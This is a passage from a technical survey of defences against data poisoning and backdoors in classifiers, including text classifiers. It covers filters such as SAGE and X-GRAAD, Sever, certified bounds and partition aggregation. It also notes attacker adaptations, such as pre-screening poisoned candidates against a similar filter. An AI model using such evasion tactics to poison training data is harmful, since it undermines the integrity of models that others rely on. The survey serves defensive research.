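
Training a detector on 22 images would overfit, so SAGE uses a network already trained on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, to place similar images close together. The score for image *i* is

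Σ *g*ⱼ exp(τ*s*ᵢⱼ) / Σ exp(τ*s*ᵢⱼ),

where both sums cover the verified images, *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity of the two images' features, and *g*ⱼ is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one. The constant τ controls how strongly the nearest images dominate. The defender removes the image if its score is at least 0.5.

Suppose τ is 13, one of the values the researchers obtained in training, and an image has a similarity of 0.6 to all 20 clean images. If its similarity to both poisoned images is 0.9, its score is 0.83 and the defender removes it. If that similarity is only 0.75, the score is 0.41 and the image stays. Because the clean images outnumber the poisoned ones by ten to one, the defender removes an image only if it resembles the poisoned images noticeably more than the clean ones.

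The first tests covered targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, with 500 of the 50,000 training images poisoned. The attacks included feature collision, gradient matching and bullseye polytope, which surrounds the target with poisoned images in feature space. In every setting, SAGE found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images. It reduced the attacks' success rates, which had ranged from 15% to 100%, to at most 5%, or one success in 20 trials. It removed between 769 and 995 images, of which 35% to 51% were clean.

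Other defences removed far more images or found far fewer of the poisoned ones. Against one version of gradient matching, SAGE and another defence, EPIC, both cut the attack's success rate to 5%, but SAGE removed about 900 images while EPIC removed about 20,000, of which only about 60 were poisoned. On TinyImageNet, SAGE found just 126 of 250 poisoned images, yet the attack's success rate fell from 30% to 10%, so removing half of the poisoned images may be enough to stop some attacks.

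In the gradient-matching tests, accuracy on ordinary images fell by up to five percentage points after cleaning. Removing examples probably doesn't explain most of this drop, because accuracy fell by a similar amount with a nearest-neighbour defence that removed only 0.4% of the images. This suggests that something else in the training differed.

Results were weaker against backdoor attacks that use correctly labelled examples. The table shows attack success on CIFAR-10 after each defence, with 1% of the data poisoned. The three Wicked Oddities attacks choose which images to poison instead of picking them at random. FLARE is a 2025 method that clusters features from all the network's layers.

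| Attack | No defence | SAGE | Activation clustering | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Wicked Oddities, patch | 89.7% | 27.2% | 89.2% | 7.0% |
| Wicked Oddities, blended | 93.8% | 46.2% | 93.8% | 10.2% |
| Wicked Oddities, stripes | 93.7% | 34.0% | 93.8% | 7.2% |
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 94.5–95.2% | 92.8–94.9% | 90.2–94.7% | 45.9–55.1% |

FLARE stopped the attacks best but ruined the classifier. Activation clustering worked well against Narcissus in this experiment but found only 4% of the Narcissus images in Lin and colleagues' tests. The two experiments differed in class balance and other details of the set-up, and a detector's score in one is a poor guide to its score in the other.

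The verified clean images need to cover every class. When Han and colleagues picked them at random, SAGE removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of about 200. Finding the two poisoned images it needs may be harder. If 1% of the data is poisoned and inspectors miss 86% of the poisoned images, as annotators did in the study mentioned earlier, they would have to look at about 1,400 images to find two poisoned ones. The method therefore suits a defender who has already traced part of an attack.

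Han and colleagues discuss adaptive attacks but didn't run any. An attacker might make the poisoned images less alike, so that the defender can infer little about the rest from the two verified ones. This could make each image less effective, but nobody has measured by how much. The attacker could do this without knowing which images the defender has verified.

### When the training data are out of reach

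Someone who downloads a trained model usually can't clean its training data. *Unmasking Backdoors* (Das, Chen and Bhuyan, 2025) proposes X-GRAAD, a defence that screens each input to a text classifier in use. It applies to networks that use attention, a mechanism that determines how much each word influences the network's processing of the others.

A backdoored classifier tends to give the trigger word unusually high attention. Its output is also unusually sensitive to that word, as measured by the gradient. The defender averages attention over all the network's layers, so that the words of a text receive an average of 1 each, and computes for every word

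(attention received − 1) × (gradient ÷ average gradient).

A trigger with an attention of 3 and four times the average gradient scores 8, while an ordinary word with an attention of 1.2 and an average gradient scores 0.2. The text gets the score of its highest-scoring word. If that score exceeds a threshold set on clean texts, the defender changes one or two characters in the word and classifies the altered text.

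Das and colleagues report that this reduces attack success more than existing defences do while preserving accuracy. Their main experiments used three attacks, BadNets, RIPPLES and LWS, on three language networks. These attacks predate the defence, so they weren't designed to evade it. The method relies on one or a few words dominating the prediction, so it might miss a trigger spread over a whole text, such as the biblical style described earlier.

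Yang and colleagues inspect the model itself to detect their latent-class attack, in which the network learns to treat an unlisted class as part of a listed one. The defender searches for an artificial input that the network classifies confidently even though its features don't resemble those of any listed class. Such an input suggests that the network has learned an extra class. The search needs only 30 clean images per listed class, but it can't identify which training examples to remove.

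### What a good detection rate leaves behind

Suppose a training set has 100,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, and a filter flags 95% of the poisoned examples and 1% of the clean ones. Removing the flagged examples takes out 95 poisoned examples and leaves five. It also takes out 999 of the 99,900 clean examples. More than nine in ten of the removed examples are therefore clean, even though the filter classifies about 99% of all examples correctly. The table shows how the share of removed examples that are clean depends on the number of poisoned examples.

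| Poisoned among 100,000 | Poisoned removed | Poisoned left | Clean removed | Poisoned share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 1 | 1,000 | 2% |
| 100 | 95 | 5 | 999 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 990 | 49% |
| 3,000 | 2,850 | 150 | 970 | 75% |

Experiments that poison a large share of the data can make a filter look more precise than it would be in use. In the CIFAR-10 tests of targeted attacks, SAGE flagged between 0.6% and 1.0% of clean images. About half of the images it removed were poisoned, because 1% of the data was poisoned. If only 0.1% were poisoned, the same detection and false-alarm rates would make that share about a tenth. RPP's best result on the mildly imbalanced data was 96.7% detection with 3.2% false alarms. At those rates, filtering 100,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, would remove about 97 poisoned examples and 3,200 clean ones.

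Filters that remove unusual examples tend to remove a larger share of rare groups than of common ones. Losing 999 clean examples matters little if they are spread evenly over the data, but if 500 of them came from a group with 1,000 examples, the classifier would have only half as many examples of that group to learn from. An attacker would then also need fewer mislabelled examples to outweigh the correct ones in that group.

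The five poisoned examples left behind would be too few for most of the attacks described so far. An attacker who needs 250 to survive could insert 5,000, twenty times as many. Having to insert so many is a serious obstacle if the defender also limits how many examples each account can add, and it could make the attack easier to notice in other ways.

That calculation assumes that the attacker can't predict which examples the filter will miss. An attacker with a similar filter could generate 2,000 candidates, discard the 1,900 or so that it flags, and insert only the remaining 100. The more closely the attacker's filter matches the defender's, the further the defender's detection rate on those 100 examples will fall below 95%.

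## Training methods that limit the damage

Some poisoned examples will get past any filter, so a defender may also want a training method that limits their effect. Some methods reduce the influence of suspicious examples during training. Others divide the training data among many models, so that each poisoned example affects only a few models.

### Leaving out the worst-fitted examples

With a trimmed loss, the defender minimises the average loss over only the best-fitted examples, for instance the best 95%:

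1. Train on all the data.
2. Calculate every example's loss and set aside the 5% with the highest.
3. Train again on the rest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the same examples stay out each time.

The loss filter that Koh and colleagues tested is close to a single round of this method. The method assumes that clean examples fit better than poisoned ones from the start, which fails if the first fit already follows the poisoned examples. In the earlier one-feature example with the squared loss, ten points at −30 with label +1 moved the weight to −0.011 and reversed every prediction. Each poisoned point then has a loss of 0.23, while the 200 clean points average 0.51. Trimming 5% of the data removes ten clean points and keeps all the poisoned ones. At the correct weight of 0.5, each poisoned point would have a loss of 128, and trimming would remove them all. A defender with a few trusted examples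 could use them for the first fit.

### Sever

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) confirmed on real data that coordinated outliers often have a lower loss than genuine examples. Its method scores examples by gradient instead of loss. Even when the model fits the poisoned examples well, their gradients must offset those of the clean data, which would otherwise move the weights. In the example above, each poisoned point has a gradient of about +20, while the clean points average −1.

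The method resembles spectral signatures, with gradients in place of a network's features:

1. Train on the data, calculate each example's gradient at the resulting weights, and subtract the mean gradient.
2. Find the direction in which the gradients vary most.
3. Score each example by the square of its gradient in that direction.
4. Stop if the scores add up to no more than clean data would produce. Otherwise, draw a random threshold between zero and the highest score, remove every example at or above it, and return to step 1.

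The random threshold makes a point's chance of removal proportional to its score. In the one-feature example, the first round removes all ten poisoned points and, on average, one clean point.

The guarantee's two main assumptions are that the gradients of the clean examples have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, whatever the weights, and that their average is close to the average over future inputs. If the attacker controls a share *a* of the training set, Sever has at least a 90% chance of finding weights at which the size of the gradient of the loss on future inputs is at most a constant times σ√*a*, apart from any imprecision in the training itself. Quadrupling this share only doubles the limit, which doesn't grow with the number of features. If the loss is convex and the weights are limited in size, a small gradient means that the loss is close to its minimum.

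Heavy-tailed data, in which a few genuine examples are extreme, break the first assumption. Those examples have large gradients too, so the defender must either tolerate large gradients from all examples or lose the rare genuine cases. The guarantee is also of little use for neural networks, because a network's gradient can be near zero at weights that perform badly or contain a backdoor. The guarantee covers only the average loss, so it doesn't protect any particular input.

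Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on the Enron spam data, using the strong attacks of Koh and colleagues. With 1% of the data poisoned, Sever's test error was 7.4%, more than double the 3% without poisoning but well below the 13.4% to 20.5% of other outlier filters. The proof of Sever's robustness may not cover this dataset, because it requires the number of clean examples to grow with the number of features, and the Enron data has more features (word counts) than emails.

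### Why a stronger penalty can backfire

In the tests by Koh and colleagues described earlier, a stronger penalty on large weights usually made attacks more damaging, even though such a penalty might seem to limit what a poisoned example can do.

The one-feature problem shows one way this can happen. The clean data are the same 200 points, with class means of −1 and +1, and the classifier has an offset, a constant that it adds to every score. Training minimises the average squared loss plus (λ/2)θ², and the penalty, as is usual, doesn't apply to the offset. Without poisoning, the boundary is at 0 and the error is 15.9% for every value of λ. The table shows the result of inserting five points at 3, labelled as the lower class.

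| Penalty λ | Weight | Boundary | Upper-class error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 19.3% | 16.1% |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 20.8% | 16.3% |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 37.1% | 20.9% |

The five insertions make the offset slightly negative. With a normal weight, this hardly matters. A strong penalty shrinks the weight, which brings all the clean scores close to zero, so the same small offset misclassifies many upper-class points.

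Demontis and colleagues found the opposite on small sets of images, so the best strength seems to depend on the data. A defender who chooses it only by accuracy on clean data won't see how the settings differ under poisoning. In the example, all three settings are equally accurate when the data is clean.

### A limit on the average loss

Testing a defence against known attacks can't rule out a better attack. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore looked for an upper limit on the loss that any attacker could cause. Their defender filters the data, then trains with a convex loss. They start from the same idea as the min-max attack described earlier, that the combined loss on clean and poisoned data is an approximate upper limit on the loss on future inputs. This requires a large clean training set and a classifier that doesn't overfit. Training minimises the combined loss, so no other weights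 θ can give a lower one. At any θ, it is at most

(average clean loss at θ) + ε · (highest loss of any feasible example at θ).

Any choice of θ gives a valid limit. Suppose some weights θ have an average hinge loss of 0.02 on clean data, and no example that passes the filter has a loss above 4. With a budget of 3%, the limit is 0.02 + 0.03 × 4 = 0.14. Every misclassified input has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the attacker can't raise the error above about 14%. The min-max attack minimises the same expression over θ, so one calculation produces both an attack and a limit on all attacks.

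Steinhardt and colleagues certified an error of at most 7% for the digits 1 and 7 and at most 10% for the dog and fish photographs, even with a budget of 30%. The best attack they found reached 4%, so these limits were fairly tight. On the two text datasets, the gap between the limit and the best attack was wide.

These figures assume that the filter knows the true class centres and removes few clean examples. When the filter estimated the centres from the poisoned data, an attacker with a 30% budget raised the error on the dog and fish photographs from 1% to 22%, more than twice the limit certified for the ideal filter. With budgets up to 5%, the researchers could still certify that both datasets were resistant.

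The calculation also needs the clean data, which a defender under attack doesn't have. Steinhardt and colleagues recommend it for comparing defences at the design stage, on datasets known to be clean. The calculation doesn't work for neural networks, because an attacker might steer their training into a bad local minimum of the loss.

### Partition aggregation

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a defence that works with neural networks and assumes nothing about the data. The defender splits the training set and lets separate models vote:

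1. Choose the number of parts, *k*, and a hash function, a fixed rule that turns each example into a whole number. The remainder after dividing that number by *k* determines the example's part.
2. Train one model on each part.
3. To classify an input, run all *k* models and return the label with the most votes. If there is a tie, return the label that comes first in a fixed order.

For images, Levine and Feizi used the sum of the pixel values as the hash. With 1,000 parts, an image whose pixel values add up to 104,327 goes into part 327. The hash depends only on the example, so an attacker can't move clean examples between parts by inserting others. Training also has to be repeatable, so the defender sorts the examples in each part and fixes the random seed. A model whose part hasn't changed then comes out exactly the same.

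An inserted example enters only one part, so it affects only one model and can change only one vote. Suppose 1,000 models give 620 votes to the winning label, 340 to the runner-up and 40 to others. At worst, each insertion takes a vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up, which reduces the lead of 280 by two. After 139 insertions, the winner is still ahead by 481 to 479. After 140, the count is 480 to 480. If ties favour the winner, the prediction survives 140 insertions, and otherwise 139. In general, the guaranteed number is

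(winner's votes − runner-up's votes − *t*) / 2, rounded down,

where *t* is 0 if ties favour the winner and 1 if they favour the runner-up. With more than two labels, the defender uses the rival that gives the smallest result.

The proof holds even if the attacker knows the hash function and can give the inserted examples any features and any label. Such an attacker can change more votes by adjusting a few pixels in each poisoned image to send it to a different part, because images in the same part can change only one vote between them.

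The defender can calculate the guarantee from data that may already contain poisoned examples. If the vote on that data has a large enough margin that 139 changes to the training set can't alter the prediction, and the attacker inserted at most 139 examples, then removing them all wouldn't change the prediction. The prediction may still be wrong, because the guarantee is only that the attack didn't change it.

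The same reasoning applies to backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not cause the error in models trained on clean data. If it does, the vote preserves the error.

A defender could also hash the account that supplied an example instead of the example itself. Each account would then affect only one vote, however many examples it added. The guarantee would hold up to a certain number of malicious accounts, which suits a system that collects user reports.

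### The cost of small parts

More parts allow a larger lead in votes but leave each model less data to learn from. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results, with the average number of images per part. The last column gives the number of insertions or removals at which the defender can still guarantee a correct prediction for half the test images.

| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
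|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Voting recovers much of the accuracy that the individual models lose. On MNIST, models trained on 20 digits each are right half the time, but their combined vote is right 93% of the time. CIFAR-10 is harder to learn from few examples. With 50 parts, the vote was right for 70% of images, whereas the ResNet-18 networks in earlier sections reached about 95% when trained on all the data. The networks here had a different design, so splitting the data may not account for the whole difference. Using 250 parts instead of 50 lowered the number of changes tolerated,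 because the models disagreed more and the winner's lead shrank as a share of the votes.

The defender has to train and run many models, but each trains quickly. For MNIST, training took 20 seconds per model on one graphics processor, or less than seven hours for all 1,200.

In the last column, the attacker can use a different set of insertions against each test image. A real attacker has to use the same set against all of them, so nine insertions would probably change far fewer than half of the predictions on CIFAR-10.

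Models that learn more from the same data can tolerate more poisoned examples. Wang and colleagues, who proposed the Lethal Dose Conjecture, changed only the data augmentation, the altered copies of images that each model trains on. This doubled the certified robustness of partition aggregation on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on GTSRB, without lowering accuracy.

Levine and Feizi count a relabelled example as one removal and one insertion, so a margin that tolerates 139 changes tolerates 69 relabellings. The defender can do much better if the attacker can change labels but not images. All the models can then share features learned from the whole set of images without labels, and only the labels need splitting. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, this version had 89% accuracy and tolerated 392 relabellings for half of the test images. It doesn't protect against insertion, because inserted images would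 affect the shared features and so every model.

### Overlapping and random parts

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the method by splitting the data into smaller parts and training each model on several of them. The training sets then overlap, so each inserted example reaches several models. The hash still determines which ones, so the defender can count how many of the affected models voted for the winning class. If some didn't, the insertion can do less harm than the simpler calculation assumes.

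In bagging, each model trains on a random sample of the data, and the models vote on the label. Suppose each model draws 50 examples at random, with repeats allowed, from 60,000 clean examples and 100 poisoned ones. About 92% of the samples contain no poisoned example, so the insertions can change each label's expected share of the vote by at most 8 percentage points and the winner's lead by at most 16. A label leading 62% to 34% would still win. Partition aggregation, which trains each model on a separate part of the data, gives almost the same limit with 1,200 parts, since 100 insertions reach at most 8.3% of the models.

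The true vote shares in bagging are averages over all possible samples. The defender can only estimate them from a limited number of models, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty. Levine and Feizi report that the bagging certificates published around the same time were also smaller than theirs for the median image on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes a simpler vote among the training examples most similar to the input. The number of neighbours is fixed and one insertion can displace only one of them, so it changes at most one vote, as in partition aggregation. In tests, this defence had looked much more robust than partition aggregation. Wang and colleagues then built a learning method from it and used that method for the models in partition aggregation, which became about as robust, so the advantage had come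 from the learning method rather than the way of voting.

### Private training

Differentially private training limits each example's influence to keep the model from revealing individual training examples. In each step, the defender shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a fixed limit, averages the gradients and adds random noise. This limits how much a poisoned example can change the weights, and the noise partly hides that change.

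In the strictest form of differential privacy, inserting one example can multiply the probability of any training outcome by at most e*ᵖ*, where a smaller *p* means more privacy. For *m* insertions, the limit is e*ᵐᵖ*. Suppose *p* is 0.1, and a classifier trained on clean data gives a certain input the attacker's label in 1% of training runs. After 39 insertions, that probability is at most 49%. After 139, the formula would allow a millionfold increase, so it no longer limits the probability. This guarantee weakens exponentially with the number of insertions, whereas the partition vote loses only two votes of its lead per insertion. A smaller *p* would make the guarantee useful against more insertions, but it requires more noise, which lowers accuracy.

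*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) lists private training as a defence against poisoning. It describes outlier removal as brittle because the filters depend on the training data and the model, both of which the attacker may already have influenced. Private training avoids that problem by treating every example the same.

### How many labels a linear classifier withstands

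*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) measures a dataset's resistance to poisoning and does not change the training. The attacker wants one input to receive a certain label and can only relabel training examples. Resistance is the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits every training label and also gives the input the attacker's label.

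They prove that finding this number exactly is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. They therefore bracket it:

- For the lower limit, they split the data into small parts, solve each part exactly and add up the results. This can't overestimate the number, because a classifier that fits the whole dataset has to fit every part as well.
- For the upper limit, they add many copies of the input with the attacker's label and train a classifier. They then count the original examples that it misclassifies. Relabelling those examples would make the classifier fit perfectly.

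On 15 datasets, the average upper limit ranged from 1% to 31% of the training examples. Relabelling two of 1,404 training digits was enough for some linear classifier to mistake one handwritten 0 for a 4. The lower limits were much weaker, averaging below one on 11 of the 15 datasets. On a census dataset with about 80,000 examples, the lower limit was zero for most inputs but above 500 for 5% of them, so it can be useful for individual predictions.

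The measure counts only classifiers that fit every altered label, whereas ordinary training can leave some labels unfitted. On a set of film reviews, the average upper limit was 1,758 label changes. An earlier method, which uses the victim's model and loss function, selected only 67 changes on average, and retraining with those changes produced the attacker's intended label 61% of the time. A large value therefore doesn't guarantee that a classifier trained in the usual way will resist an attack. The value also can't be converted into a number of insertions, because an attacker who inserts examples leaves the correct labels in place.

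### Certified tolerance and the needs of attackers

The guarantees cover different things, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.

| Method | What it protects | Attacker's changes | Limit stated as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sever | Average loss | Insertions and removals | Share |
| Loss limit of Steinhardt and colleagues | Average loss | Insertions | Share |
| Partition and finite aggregation | One prediction | Insertions and removals | Count |
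| Partition aggregation with shared features | One prediction | Relabelling | Count |
| Bagging | One prediction, with high probability | Insertions and removals | Count |
| Private training | Probability of one prediction | Insertions and removals | Count |
| Measure of Gupta and colleagues | One prediction of a perfectly fitting linear classifier | Relabelling | Count |

On MNIST, partition aggregation tolerates 448 changes to the training set, or 0.7% of it, for half of the test images. This is well below the 3%, or 1,800 images, that the indiscriminate attacks in earlier sections often used. On CIFAR-10, it tolerates nine changes, while the guided-diffusion attacks of Souri and colleagues sometimes succeeded with 25 images and usually with 50.

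An attack that exceeds the certified number may still fail. The proof assumes every insertion changes a vote, and few real examples would be that effective. Small parts make changing a vote easier, since one image inserted among 20 clean ones already amounts to 5% of the clean images. Souri and colleagues computed their images against networks trained on the whole dataset, so their results don't show how many images an attacker would need to defeat a vote.

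More data helps here, even against backdoors that need the same number of examples however large the training set is. A defender with ten times as much data can divide it into ten times as many parts of the same size and train a model on each. If the models' votes split in the same proportions as before, the vote tolerates about ten times as many insertions. At the CIFAR-10 rate of nine insertions for 50,000 images, tolerating 250 insertions would take about 1.4 million images and about 1,400 models, and the vote would still be only about 70% accurate.
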